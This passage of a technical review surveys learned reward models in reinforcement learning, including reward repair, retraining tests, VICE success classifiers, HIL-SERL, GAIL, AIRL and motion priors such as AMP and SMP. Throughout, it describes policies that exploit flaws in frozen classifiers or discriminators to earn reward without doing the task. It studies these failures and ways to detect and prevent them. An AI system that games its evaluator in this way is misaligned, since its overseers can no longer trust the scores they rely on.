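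But these rewards are only partly learned. Each is the number of the current stage plus a classifier term between −1/3 and 1/3, so a classifier error can never outweigh progress to the next stage. Training on the new task also requires knowing the current stage, so the new policy still gets evidence of its progress that doesn't depend on the classifier.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* also learns only part of the reward, a correction added to a hand-written reward. In one task, Glucose Monitoring, the policy gives insulin to a simulated diabetic patient, and the hand-written reward puts saving money above the patient's health. In each round, a program standing in for a human judge compares the current policy's behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few expert examples.

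The fitting procedure discourages changes to the hand-written reward where it already agrees with the comparison. Where they disagree, the procedure is biased towards lowering the reward of the worse behaviour rather than raising that of the better one. Both effects weaken over successive rounds, in case the hand-written reward is wrong in other ways.

Citing McKinney and colleagues as their reason, the researchers trained new policies on the repaired rewards for Glucose Monitoring, a motorway traffic task and a pandemic lockdown task. The new policies came close to the best achievable performance in all three. The researchers then continued training for longer than they had trained policies during the repair. Performance held up in the traffic task and improved in the pandemic task, but in Glucose Monitoring it eventually fell after much longer training.

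These rewards may transfer well because the hand-written part gives a new policy some guidance everywhere, and because the reference policy keeps other behaviour in the comparisons. This explanation is a guess without the same test on rewards learned from scratch in these tasks. The results are also averaged over only three random seeds.

The researchers advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. That seems sensible if nothing else changes, but a stronger algorithm could find the reward's mistakes in fewer steps. McKinney and colleagues give the chance to use a stronger algorithm as one reason for wanting a reusable reward.

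### Testing the reward by retraining

A sampler's success therefore can't show that the reward model is sound. In HalfCheetah, the sampler's score moved in the opposite direction from the relearners' scores, and in the two-room gridworld it hardly moved while the relearners' behaviour changed completely. Engineers can test the reward more directly with a retraining test, in which they freeze it, train several new policies on it and check what those policies do.

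The usual check, accuracy on held-back comparisons, takes less work than this, but a reward can pass it and still train a bad policy. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports reward models that had high accuracy but trained policies that did very badly on the true reward. The learned rewards even scored those policies above policies trained on the true reward.

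Inspecting the reward model directly can mislead in the other direction, by making a reward that works look wrong. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained a reward model in a gridworld where the policy should reach a goal block. The model had learned to give a high reward when no goal block was visible, which happens when the policy is standing on the only one. In a new version with two goal blocks, it gave about 0 for reaching a goal, where the true reward was 1. But it scored every other position slightly lower, so policies trained on it did almost as well as those trained on the true reward.

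A retraining test also needs careful interpretation because, as Michaud and colleagues point out, bad behaviour may come from a bad reward or from a training algorithm that failed to optimise a good one. Scoring both the sampler and the relearner with the frozen reward helps distinguish these causes. If the relearner behaves worse but scores higher, the problem is the reward. If it behaves worse and scores lower, it never learned to earn the reward, perhaps because the reward gave it too little guidance at the start.

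Someone also has to judge the relearner's behaviour without relying on the reward model. McKinney and colleagues could use a true score, but a real task requires human inspection or other independent evidence. Even then, passing a test shows only that the reward works under the conditions tested. In Glucose Monitoring, a reward that failed under longer training would have passed a short test.

### When only the policy matters

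Many engineers would reply that they don't need a reusable reward, because they can discard the reward model once they have a good policy. McKinney and colleagues accept that this may be fine for someone who needs a policy only for the exact environment it trained in. They object to calling the method reward learning, since in their view it is then at most a way to learn a policy from preferences. That objection to the name is fair, but it gives someone with a working policy no reason to worry.

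The reply holds if the policy will work under the conditions it trained in, someone has checked its behaviour independently, and nobody will use the reward model again. Engineers still need to test the policy itself rather than rely on a high score from the reward model.

The reply stops holding when the same task needs a new policy. Mu and colleagues give the example of replacing a two-fingered gripper with a three-fingered one. The old policy's actions don't fit the new hand, but a reward for approaching, grasping and moving the object still could. The reply never applies to some researchers, who build motion models for simulated characters specifically for reuse.

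It also doesn't apply to a language-model developer who downloads someone else's reward model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) used 17 reward models to train the same language model. Results dropped sharply when the reward model had been trained from a different model than the policy, even if both models came from the same original base. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores often failed to improve the policy. The researchers advise developers to copy the recipe for a good reward model rather than reuse the trained model itself.

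Engineers with a jointly trained reward can do something similar by keeping the comparisons. A person's judgement of two clips stays valid when the policy changes, so the old comparisons can help train a new reward model. If most of them show clips of skilled behaviour, though, the engineers will need new labels on the new policy's first attempts.

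## Success classifiers that reward robots

A comparison shows which of two attempts is better, but not whether either succeeded. For many robot tasks, success is what matters, and a person can show what it looks like without operating the robot. For example, they can put a mug on a coaster and take pictures to train a success classifier.

### The logarithm of the success probability

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, turn the classifier's output into a reward with the formula

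r(s) = log p(success | s)

where s is the current state, here a camera image. The reward is 0 when the classifier is certain of success and negative otherwise. Raising the probability from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 2.3 to the reward, as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1, while going from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.1. So the policy gains a lot by making a hopeless state slightly more promising and, unlike with log-odds, very little by making an accepted state look even better. Singh and colleagues note that the logarithm often rises smoothly as the robot approaches the goal, which gives the policy some guidance before its first success.

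The policy can still exploit any gaps in the classifier's examples of failure. If every example shows a mug standing beside the coaster, for instance, the classifier might give a mug lying on its side a score of 0.9. According to Singh and colleagues, a classifier trained beforehand avoids this only if its failure examples cover the entire state space.

### Labelling everything the policy does as failure

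*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced a joint method, usually called VICE, in which the policy supplies the missing failures. The user provides only examples of success. In each round, the policy acts and the program adds every state the policy visits to the failures, as the Stanford slides propose. The program then retrains the classifier on the original successes and the enlarged set of failures, and the policy trains on the new reward.

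If the policy learns to topple the mug, hundreds of pictures of toppled mugs enter the training data as failures. Their score falls towards zero, so the policy has to try something else.

The cost is that real successes also get the label "failure", and balanced batches limit the damage. To see by how much, let p(s) be the density of state s among the success examples, meaning how common it is there, and q(s) its density among the states the policy visits. With balanced batches, the best possible classifier outputs

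C(s) = p(s) / (p(s) + q(s))

The classifier outputs 0.5 at the goal, the worst case described earlier, when the two densities are equal there. That would require the policy to spend all its time at the goal, but a robot arm starts each attempt somewhere else. If half of the visited states are successes of the same kinds and in the same proportions as the examples, the classifier gives those successes 0.67. If a tenth are, it gives them 0.91.

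Without balanced batches, the classifier's output at the goal can be much lower. If it trains on 80 success examples and 19,000 visited states, roughly the amounts in one of the robot experiments below, and weights every example equally, the optimal output at the goal is 0.004 for a policy that is always there. In theory this does little harm, because the imbalance multiplies the odds of success by the same factor in every state and leaves their order unchanged. But a network could be right 99.6 per cent of the time by calling everything a failure, and the reward for the same real success would keep falling as the store of visited states grew. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a robot system that draws equal numbers of goal examples and negatives, and Stanford's 2025 course slides still recommend a 50/50 balance.

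Balanced batches do not always keep the classifier's output for successful states at 0.5 or above, although an earlier version of the Stanford slides says they do. Suppose the task is to put a book into either of two free slots on a shelf, the examples show both slots equally often, and the policy always uses the left one. Counting only final states, the left slot has density 0.5 among the examples and 1 among the policy's states, so the classifier gives it 0.33. The right slot gets 1. The policy would therefore earn a higher reward by switching slots, even though both placements succeed.

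*Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) traces this kind of problem to VICE's implicit assumption that the person who provides the examples of success visits each state as often as the robot does. The examples show where the person succeeded, but the probability of success in a state also depends on how often the person was there without succeeding. In the paper's example, a person tidies objects onto a shelf at eye level, while the robot mostly works near the floor. The robot would learn to favor higher shelves, even though they may be much harder for it to reach.

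Real classifiers also train on a limited number of pictures and can learn to recognise them individually. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes how this happens with discriminators trained on whole demonstrations. At first only the expert succeeds, so the discriminator can use success to tell the expert from the policy. Once the policy succeeds as well, the discriminator can reduce its error only by finding irrelevant peculiarities of the expert's examples. In the extreme case, a successful attempt can receive as little reward as a failed one. With goal pictures, the peculiarity might be the afternoon light in the photographs of the mug.

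One possible repair is to treat the policy's states as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures instead of labelling them all failures. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) does this for stored robot data. Its loss counts all unlabelled data as failures, then subtracts the expected contribution of the successes among them. This requires an estimate of the share of successes, which the researchers set to 0.5 throughout.

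The best classifier under this loss outputs the assumed share multiplied by p(s)/q(s). For a policy that always succeeds, the correct share is 1, which gives the correct output of 1 at the goal. If the share is fixed at 0.5, the output there is 0.5, the same as with ordinary balanced batches. A fixed share is reasonable for stored data, which doesn't change. In joint training, the share rises as the policy improves, so engineers would have to keep measuring how often the policy actually succeeds, and that requires independent evidence.

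### A reward with no slope

Joint training can also fail before the policy has ever succeeded. Early on, the pictures of the finished task look nothing like what the robot is doing, so the classifier can separate the two almost perfectly. It then gives every state the policy can reach a success probability near zero. States on the way to success also count as failures, so a hand reaching for the mug may get no more reward than a hand waving in the air. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) notes that telling the states apart is easier than reaching the goal, especially early in training, and concludes that regularising the classifier is critical.

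*MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates why the choice of regularisation matters, using a maze in which the policy starts in the top left corner and must reach the bottom right. An ordinary classifier trained to convergence gives the policy almost no signal, but common forms of regularisation, such as early stopping, can create false reward peaks that lead the policy to the wrong place.

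Li and colleagues' own remedy is to measure how firmly the data rule out success at each state. In principle, they would fit the classifier twice for each state, once with that state added to the data as a success and once as a failure. The reward is p₁/(p₁ + p₀), where p₁ is the first classifier's probability that the state is a success and p₀ is the second classifier's probability that it is a failure. Fitting two networks for every state would take far too long, so they train a network to approximate the result.

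Suppose the classifier is a table that records each state separately, and the policy has visited a state n times, always with the label "failure". Adding one success makes p₁ equal to 1/(n + 1), while p₀ is 1, so the formula gives a reward of 1/(n + 2). An unvisited state gets 0.5, and one with eight visits gets 0.1. The reward therefore encourages the policy to visit unfamiliar states. If the classifier is instead a network that generalises between similar states, the reward is also higher near the examples of success.

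Singh and colleagues use a simpler technique called mixup, which trains the classifier on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels, so that its output changes gradually between failure and success. In their simulations, mixup greatly helped with opening a door and picking up a ball but slightly hurt performance at pushing a mug. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* instead adds a bonus for visiting novel states, so the policy's total reward still varies when the classifier's reward is flat.

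### Asking a person about the best-looking states

According to Singh and colleagues, VICE usually needed around 50,000 goal examples for tasks with images, plus millions of steps of experience, which is impractical on a real robot. They reduced the experience needed by reusing stored states as negative examples, and replaced most of the goal examples with occasional questions to a person.

At fixed intervals, their program picks the state with the highest predicted probability of success since the last question, and a person looks at the image and says whether it shows success. Machine learning systems more commonly ask about the examples on which the classifier is least certain, but that worked less well here. The aim is to remove the mistakes that a policy seeking high scores can exploit, which are only the states that the classifier wrongly accepts.

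The researchers tested four versions on a real robot arm, with camera images as its only input. The arm had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box without creases, and put a book into one of several free slots on a shelf. Each task had 80 success examples. The fixed classifier was trained once, before the policy. The queried classifier started the same way but kept training on the person's answers. The joint classifier was VICE with stored experience, and the last version combined VICE with the questions. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

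| Task | Questions asked | Robot time | Fixed | Queried | Joint | Joint and queried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug onto coaster | 25 | 1.5 hours | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Cloth over box | 50 | 4 hours | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Book onto shelf | 75 | 3 hours | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The person labelled well under 1 per cent of the states the robot visited. Neither the questions nor the automatic failure labels were enough alone, and which worked better depended on the task. Ten trials per task is a small sample, and a learned policy's success can depend on luck during training. The simulations are more reassuring about luck because they included five training runs per method. In the simulated door task, the combined version reached nearly 100 per cent success, while the fixed classifier failed in all runs but one. The combined version's results also varied less between runs than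 those of the queried or joint classifiers.

In the combined version, the person's answer changes the training data only when it is yes, which adds the image to the success examples. A no adds nothing, because VICE already counts the state as a failure. Singh and colleagues introduced the questions to catch false successes, but in the combined version the answers offset the failure labels that VICE wrongly gives to real successes.

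A single yes can have a large effect on training. Suppose it adds an 81st success example when the robot has stored 6,000 states. With balanced batches, that image then appears in training as a success about 74 times as often as it appears as a failure. This helps explain how a few dozen answers could make such a difference.

The zeros for the fixed classifier are less informative about freezing in general, because that classifier was a weak baseline, which Singh and colleagues call naive. As with the Atari reward model trained only on early play, no one deliberately collected the failures that a policy was likely to exploit.

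### Collecting the hard cases before training

Five years later, researchers from the same Berkeley laboratory got excellent results with classifiers trained beforehand. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presented a software package for training robots, with support for both ordinary classifiers and VICE. In their experiments, the researchers used an ordinary classifier for two tasks, routing a cable into a tight clip and moving an object between two bins. A third task, inserting a component into a circuit board, used a hand-written reward based on the arm's position. Each run started from 20 human demonstrations. The cable policy trained in 31 minutes, and the two policies for moving the object there and back took 105 minutes together. All the policies succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials.

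*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extends the system to harder tasks under the name HIL-SERL. To collect training data for the classifier, an operator steers the robot through the task and presses a button when it is complete. This typically produces 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure in about five minutes. If necessary, the operator also collects images that the classifier wrongly accepts or rejects. When the task is to insert a memory card, a useful failure would be a card in the slot but not pushed all the way in.

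The classifier then stays fixed, and the policy gets a positive reward only when the classifier labels the task complete. During training, the operator watches the robot and takes over when it gets stuck or starts to go wrong. The operator intervenes often at first and eventually not at all. The table compares some of the results with those of policies trained to imitate human actions.

| Task | Classifier accuracy | Training time | Imitation | HIL-SERL |
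|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 97% | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 96% | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 98% | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 96% | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 97% | 1 hour | 46% | 100% |

These success rates come from 100 trials per task. After the robot used four of the learned policies to assemble parts of a computer, the computer booted, a check that didn't depend on any classifier. For another task, whipping a single block out of a Jenga tower, a person labelled the end of each attempt instead of a classifier.

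These results can't be explained by the accuracy figures alone. An attempt at inserting the memory card lasts up to 100 steps. If a classifier wrongly accepted 5 per cent of failure images at random, over 99 per cent of attempts that never succeeded would still include at least one accepted image, and the policy could earn its reward by doing almost anything. The remaining errors were presumably concentrated in images close to completion, or were mostly successes that the classifier missed.

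### Why a frozen classifier can be enough

The simplest reason is that each of these classifiers judges only one task in one workspace, using cameras that the researchers chose and cropped for the purpose, and the arm always starts within a few centimetres of the same place. A thousand examples of failure can cover much of what those cameras will see. Covering every state is hopeless for a robot that roams around a building, but much less so for a gripper above a memory slot.

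The reward is also all or nothing. Once the classifier accepts a state, the policy gains nothing by making it look more like a success, so a trick that scores 1.0 has no advantage over a real success that scores 0.9. A trick can still earn more than a real success if it is faster, because later rewards are discounted. With a discount factor of 0.97 per step, as in the memory-card task, a reward after 20 steps is worth 0.54 and one after 50 steps is worth only 0.22.

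Demonstrations and human corrections probably also limit distribution shift. They make up half of each training batch, and maps of the arm's positions show the policy concentrating around them. The operator also stands beside the robot and can see false successes that the camera misses. Taking over makes the behavior that fooled the classifier rarer, but any reward already given for it stays in the data.

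Luo, Xu and colleagues say the interventions helped the policy learn, but their experiments don't test whether the interventions also protect the classifier. Without interventions, success fell to 48 per cent for the memory card and 0 for the dashboard, even with ten times as many demonstrations. Those policies may have failed only because they never found a way to do the task. The pan-flipping policy still reached 100 per cent without an operator to correct it, so at least one frozen classifier didn't need that protection.

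HIL-SERL didn't include a version with a jointly trained classifier, which makes the contrast with Singh and colleagues hard to interpret. It also used demonstrations, pretrained vision networks and a faster learning algorithm, which the 2019 experiments lacked. Its results do show that a frozen classifier can support near-perfect policies on difficult physical tasks, so continued retraining isn't a general requirement. But freezing the classifier doesn't obviously take less human effort. Singh and colleagues needed 80 pictures and at most 75 answers per task, while HIL-SERL needed 1,200 labelled images, at least 20 demonstrations and an attentive operator.

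*REBOOT* (2023) combines the two schedules to train a robot hand on a new task, partly with stored experience from other tasks and objects. A new VICE classifier, with pictures of the new goal as its successes, would give nearly all of that experience a negligible reward, and the policy would learn nothing from it. So the system scores old experience with other objects once, with earlier classifiers, and leaves those rewards fixed. New experience and old experience with the same object get their rewards from a VICE classifier that continues to change.

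### Dropping the separate classifier

Eysenbach and colleagues remove the separate reward. Most reinforcement learning algorithms for robots already train a second network, called a critic, to predict how much reward will follow from an action. In their method, recursive classification of examples, the critic instead predicts whether the task will be solved, and the policy chooses the actions with the highest predictions.

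The network is trained to output 1 on the success examples. For any other state and action, the target is γw/(1 + γw), where w = C/(1 − C) is the odds corresponding to C, the network's output one step later, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99, a step that leads to an output of 0.5 gets a target of about 0.5, and a step that leads to an output of 0 gets a target of 0. A state on the way to success is therefore not simply labelled a failure, as it is in VICE. Most of the targets come from the network's own predictions, but the success examples anchor them to outside evidence.

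The researchers tried this on seven simulated manipulation tasks, with 200 success examples for each. The method solved tasks such as hammering a nail and picking an object out of a bin. The other methods, including VICE and versions of some methods with a frozen reward, made no progress on those tasks. But the network's predictions were poorly calibrated, so an output of 0.9 did not mean a 90 per cent chance of success. The method also struggled with camera-image versions of the harder tasks.

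## Discriminators and pre-trained motion models in imitation learning

A picture of a finished task shows what a robot should achieve, but not how it should move. For an animated character that has to walk like a zombie, the task is to move in a particular way, so the examples have to be recordings of movement. Learning from such recordings is called imitation learning. The evaluator is usually a discriminator, which learns to tell the recorded behaviour from the policy's and normally trains alongside the policy. Freezing the discriminator tends to work poorly, but researchers have recently had success using a frozen generative model of the recordings instead.

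### The best possible discriminator

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) borrows the discriminator from generative adversarial networks (GANs), where one network makes pictures and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. In this method, GAIL, the discriminator receives a state and an action and outputs D, the probability that the pair came from the expert's demonstrations. Training alternates between updating the discriminator on pairs from the expert and the policy, and updating the policy on a reward that rises with D.

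For an ideal discriminator, D has a simple formula. Let p be the density of a particular pair in the expert's behaviour and q its density in the policy's. Training maximises the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, and with equal amounts of data from both sources this pair contributes

p log D + q log(1 − D)

An ideal discriminator can output any value for any pair, so each contribution can be maximised separately. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) takes the same approach. Setting the derivative, p/D − q/(1 − D), to zero gives p(1 − D) = qD, and therefore

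D = p / (p + q)

VICE's success classifier follows the same formula, with success examples in place of the expert's behaviour.

A common choice of reward, used in *Learning Sparse Rewarded Tasks from Sub-Optimal Demonstrations* (2020), is −log(1 − D). Suppose a movement makes up 10 per cent of the expert's behaviour and 2 per cent of the policy's. Then D is 0.83 and the reward is 1.79. If the percentages are swapped, D is 0.17 and the reward is 0.18. The policy therefore earns more reward by shifting from movements it makes too often to those it makes too rarely. Ho and Ermon show that, with an ideal discriminator, this process reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the policy's behaviour and the expert's, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two distributions match.

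The automatic label "policy" causes fewer problems for discriminators than the automatic label "failure" does for success classifiers. The "policy" label is always correct, and it pushes a good movement's score below 0.5 only if the policy makes that movement more often than the expert does.

### Getting a reusable reward out of the discriminator

If GAIL succeeds completely, p equals q for every pair, so D is 0.5 everywhere and every action earns the same reward of 0.69. A new policy trained with an ideal discriminator frozen at that point would get no information about which actions to prefer.

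Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that a useful reward remains. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what reward an expert was pursuing from the expert's behaviour. Their method, AIRL, uses

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π)

where π is the probability that the current policy gives to the action, which the program already knows, and f is a function it has to learn. Dividing D by 1 − D gives exp(f)/π, so a log-odds reward equals f − log π. Classifier, reward function and policy are thus trained together. Fitting the classifier changes f, f sets the reward, and each policy update changes π in the classifier's formula.

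When the policy matches the expert, D is again 0.5 everywhere, but this now requires exp(f) to equal π. If the expert turns left at a junction 80 per cent of the time and right 20 per cent, f is −0.22 for left and −1.61 for right. f therefore retains the expert's preference, whereas GAIL's reward no longer contains it.

That preference is specific to one maze, though. If someone blocked the left-hand corridor, f would still favour turning left. AIRL therefore splits f into two parts, which *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out. With the first part restricted to states, the formula is

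f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where s is the current state, s′ the next state and γ the discount factor. The h terms give credit for moving to a more promising state. Over a long run they largely cancel, so h can absorb information about the route and leave g to describe the goal.

This works if each action has only one possible result and the expert chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their long-term value, which is the usual assumption in this field. The logarithm of the expert's action probability is then r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the true reward and V is the value of a state. This has the same form as f, so g can match r and h can match V.

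Under these assumptions, g recovers the true reward up to a constant if that reward depends only on the state and the environment's states are sufficiently interconnected. A true reward that also penalizes effort, as HalfCheetah's does, doesn't meet the first condition. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the same restriction to state-only rewards.

*ARM-IRL* (2025) calls a reward disentangled if it has the same best policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics considered. Fu, Luo and Levine report that AIRL's rewards transferred to changed environments, while other methods tended to recover brittle rewards. But the argument covers only behaviour that the expert or the policy has shown. Nothing determines the learned function f elsewhere, so a frozen AIRL reward could still have false peaks like those McKinney and colleagues found in the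 room their samplers avoided.

### Why joint training can go round in circles

All of this assumes that training makes the policy match the expert. That may not happen, even when both networks can represent the solution. A simple example is a game in which one player chooses x to minimise the product xy and the other chooses y to maximise it. The solution is x = 0 and y = 0. Here x can stand for the gap between the policy's behaviour and the expert's, and y for how steeply the discriminator's score rises with x, where a higher score means the behaviour looks less like the expert's.

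If both players adjust their numbers at the same time, each in the direction that helps them most, with a step size of 0.1, the new x is x − 0.1y and the new y is y + 0.1x. When these are squared and added, the cross terms cancel, so the new squared distance from the solution is 1.01(x² + y²). Each step therefore multiplies the distance by √1.01, and after 100 steps the players are about 1.64 times as far from the solution as when they started.

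While y is positive, x moves towards zero, but y is still positive when x gets there, so x overshoots. By the time the discriminator has reversed its slope, the policy is too far off on the other side. Smaller steps only slow this down. With a step size of 0.01, the distance still grows by about 5 per cent over 1,000 steps.

One remedy is a gradient penalty, which discourages steep changes in the discriminator's output around real examples. *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021), a paper on character animation, explains that a steep slope there can make the policy overshoot the real data instead of settling on it. The equivalent in the game is to subtract a multiple of y² from the second player's payoff. With a penalty of 0.25y² and a start at x = 1 and y = 0, the players' distance from the solution falls to about a seventh of its initial value after 100 steps.

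In practice, the penalty was the most important of the AMP components that Peng and colleagues tested. When they removed it, performance fluctuated widely during training, and the trained characters moved with visible flaws.

Another remedy is to give the two networks separate learning rates. Heusel and colleagues proved in 2017 that this can make GAN training converge to a local equilibrium under certain assumptions. The xy game doesn't meet those assumptions, and with steps of size a and b it still spirals outwards by a factor of √(1 + ab) per step. But with the penalty of 0.25y², a fast second player keeps y close to its best value, 2x. The first player then moves steadily towards zero, so in this case it helps if the discriminator keeps up with the policy.

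AMP trains its discriminator on a store of old policy samples as well as new ones to keep it from overfitting to the latest batch. Suppose a character now moves exactly like the recorded actor, but half of the stored samples show an old habit of dragging one foot. The best discriminator scores the natural movement at 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, and foot-dragging at 0. Without the store, neither dataset would contain foot-dragging, so training would no longer keep its score low and the habit could return.

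### A discriminator that wins too early

The xy game leaves out another difficulty, called saturation. At the start of training, a character flails and falls over, which looks nothing like a person walking. According to a survey by Li, Hutter and Krause (2025), *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations*, the discriminator can then quickly become overconfident, leaving the policy without an informative reward. Success classifiers have the same problem before a robot's first success.

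Suppose the policy improves a very poor movement enough to raise D from 0.0001 to 0.001. The reward −log(1 − D) rises by only 0.0009, which is easily lost in training noise, whereas a log-odds reward would rise by 2.3. But if the policy's behaviour doesn't overlap with the expert's, the formula gives D = 0 for everything the policy does, whether it is nearly right or completely wrong. The Jensen–Shannon divergence then stays at its maximum, and only the imperfections of a real discriminator can provide a slope.

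AMP reduces saturation by replacing the usual classification loss with a squared error. Its discriminator learns to output 1 for recorded motion and −1 for the policy's. The usual loss keeps falling as outputs on correctly classified examples become more extreme, whereas the squared error rises once an output passes its target. The best output is (p − q)/(p + q), where p and q are the probability densities of the recorded motion and the policy's motion. AMP turns an output d into the reward 1 − 0.25(d − 1)², clipped below at 0. If a character matches the recordings perfectly, the best output is 0 and the reward is 0.75.

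Li and colleagues also describe methods based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to become the other. Unlike the Jensen–Shannon divergence, it still changes when the two don't overlap. Gradient penalties can also help by limiting the sharpness of the boundary between the two kinds of motion.

Another option is to train the discriminator more slowly so it doesn't get too far ahead of the policy. This conflicts with the advice from the penalised xy game, where a fast discriminator prevented overshooting. The right relative speed therefore depends on whether saturation or oscillation is the bigger problem, and it may change during a run.

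### Characters trained with their own discriminator

AMP stands for Adversarial Motion Priors, where a motion prior is a learned measure of how natural a movement is, or how well it fits a style. The character's total reward is the average of a hand-written task reward, such as one for reaching a target, and the discriminator's style reward. The discriminator's input contains no information about the task, only two consecutive moments of movement, described by features such as the joints' rotations and speeds and the positions of the hands and feet.

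The choice of input features for the discriminator matters a great deal. When Peng and colleagues left out joint velocities, a character that was supposed to roll sometimes held a fixed pose on the ground instead. The discriminator could in principle have worked out the velocities from two consecutive poses, but it didn't learn to do so well enough.

With all the features, AMP could learn from unsorted recordings. Given separate clips of people walking and people punching, a character learned to walk up to a target and punch it, although no clip showed both. When imitating single clips, AMP was usually somewhat less accurate than a method that tracks a recording frame by frame. On a backflip, for example, the average error in joint positions was 15 centimetres for AMP and 8 centimetres for tracking.

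AMP also had two characteristic failures. Given many varied recordings, a policy could learn to imitate only a few of them, which is called mode collapse. The other failure was that a character meant to learn a front flip learned to shuffle forwards without falling. Shuffling is probably easier to discover, and because the style reward is never negative, a character that stays upright keeps collecting whatever small reward the shuffling earns.

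Each AMP policy needs its own discriminator, and training each one requires the original recordings. Peng and colleagues thought that a discriminator could in principle serve several tasks because it receives no information about the task. But they warned that the discriminator could be hard to transfer because its negative examples come from a policy doing one particular task.

### Freezing the discriminator

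In *SMP*, Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy and discriminator together with AMP, froze the discriminator, and used it to train new policies on the same task. The task was to walk to a target in one of 12 styles. According to a separate classifier, the new policies moved in the right style only 21 per cent of the time on average, compared with 96 per cent for ordinary AMP.

Their task performance fell much less, from 0.87 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the "aeroplane" style (walking with arms spread), the task score didn't fall at all, but the style was never right. The discriminator also became less accurate as the new policies trained. Mu and colleagues conclude that the policies were exploiting the discriminator's errors, often with unnatural movements that scored highly.

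The formula for the best discriminator helps explain this. By the end of a good run, p and q are nearly equal, so an ideal discriminator gives about 0.5 to all natural movement. For movements that neither the actor nor the recent policy makes, p and q are both zero and the formula is undefined. The network still gives these movements a score. If that score happens to be high, the old policy need never find it, but a new policy may well do so while learning to walk. Stored samples reduce this problem, but they cover only the mistakes made in one run.

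The frozen discriminator is a slightly unfair baseline because it was trained to supervise one policy at one stage. A discriminator trained on failures from many policies and tasks might do better, as *AMP* suggested.

A frozen discriminator can work if the policy has less freedom. *ASE* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2022) first trains a low-level policy together with a discriminator on 187 clips of everyday movement and sword fighting. The low-level policy also takes a list of numbers that selects a skill, and it learns to produce natural movement for any valid list. For each new task, *ASE* freezes both networks and trains a high-level policy that only selects skills, six times a second.

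The high-level policy can still cause unnatural jitter by switching skills too abruptly, so its reward includes the frozen discriminator's score. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that policies trained against a fixed discriminator often exploit its quirks, but report that the low-level policy's constraints "largely eliminated" this. Their explanation is plausible because the discriminator was trained on the low-level policy's movements, and the high-level policy can produce little else. However, their main experiments measure task performance, variety of skills and recovery from falls, so the claim seems to be based on how the movements look.

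The constraint can lower task scores. At moving to a given location, ASE scored 0.45, while policies trained from scratch scored 0.67 with frantic, unnatural movements. ASE did better at reaching for a point with the sword, scoring 0.75 against 0.56. Training the low-level policy took about ten days on one graphics processor and used roughly ten years of simulated experience.

### Freezing a model of the recordings instead

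Mu and colleagues' Score-Matching Motion Priors (SMP) allows the policy to move freely and changes the evaluator instead. They train a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators, only on recordings of human movement. They add random noise to ten-frame clips, and the model learns to predict that noise. Because this training doesn't involve the policy, there is no adversarial game to destabilise it.

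The model then stays frozen. To score a new character, the program adds noise to the character's last ten frames and compares the model's prediction of the noise with the noise it added. The reward is exp(−w × error), where the error is the squared difference and w is a constant. If the movement resembles the recordings, the error is small and the reward is close to 1. Mu and colleagues average the errors at three fixed noise levels, because choosing the level at random made the reward too erratic.

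Although SMP's motion model is frozen, the same movement can earn different rewards at different times during policy training, because SMP divides each error by its running average. This keeps the reward from vanishing early in training, when the policy's errors are large.

*FMP* (Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a related method, the Flow-Matching Motion Prior. It also partly covers the policy's movement with noise, but then uses a frozen generative model to turn it back into a clean movement. The result resembles what the robot just did but is more natural, and the policy earns more reward for staying close to it. The running average stops updating after an initial phase, so the reward is fixed from then on.

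The table compares these methods. Style accuracy and joint error are averages over 12 styles and 6 single clips. Fréchet distance compares the distribution of a policy's movements with that of human recordings. A value of 1 is the distance between two sets of human recordings.

| Measure | Tested by | No motion prior | AMP, trained jointly | AMP, frozen | SMP | FMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
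| Style accuracy | Mu and colleagues | – | 96% | 21% | 96% | – |
| Joint error | Mu and colleagues | – | 4.6 cm | 24.6 cm | 4.6 cm | – |
| Steering, task score | Mu and colleagues | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.91 | – |
| Dodgeball, task score | Mu and colleagues | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.73 | – |
| Goal reaching, Fréchet distance | Cheng and colleagues | 233 | 1.9 | 316 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Steering, Fréchet distance | Cheng and colleagues | 193 | 2.2 | 253 | 4.1 | 4.0 |

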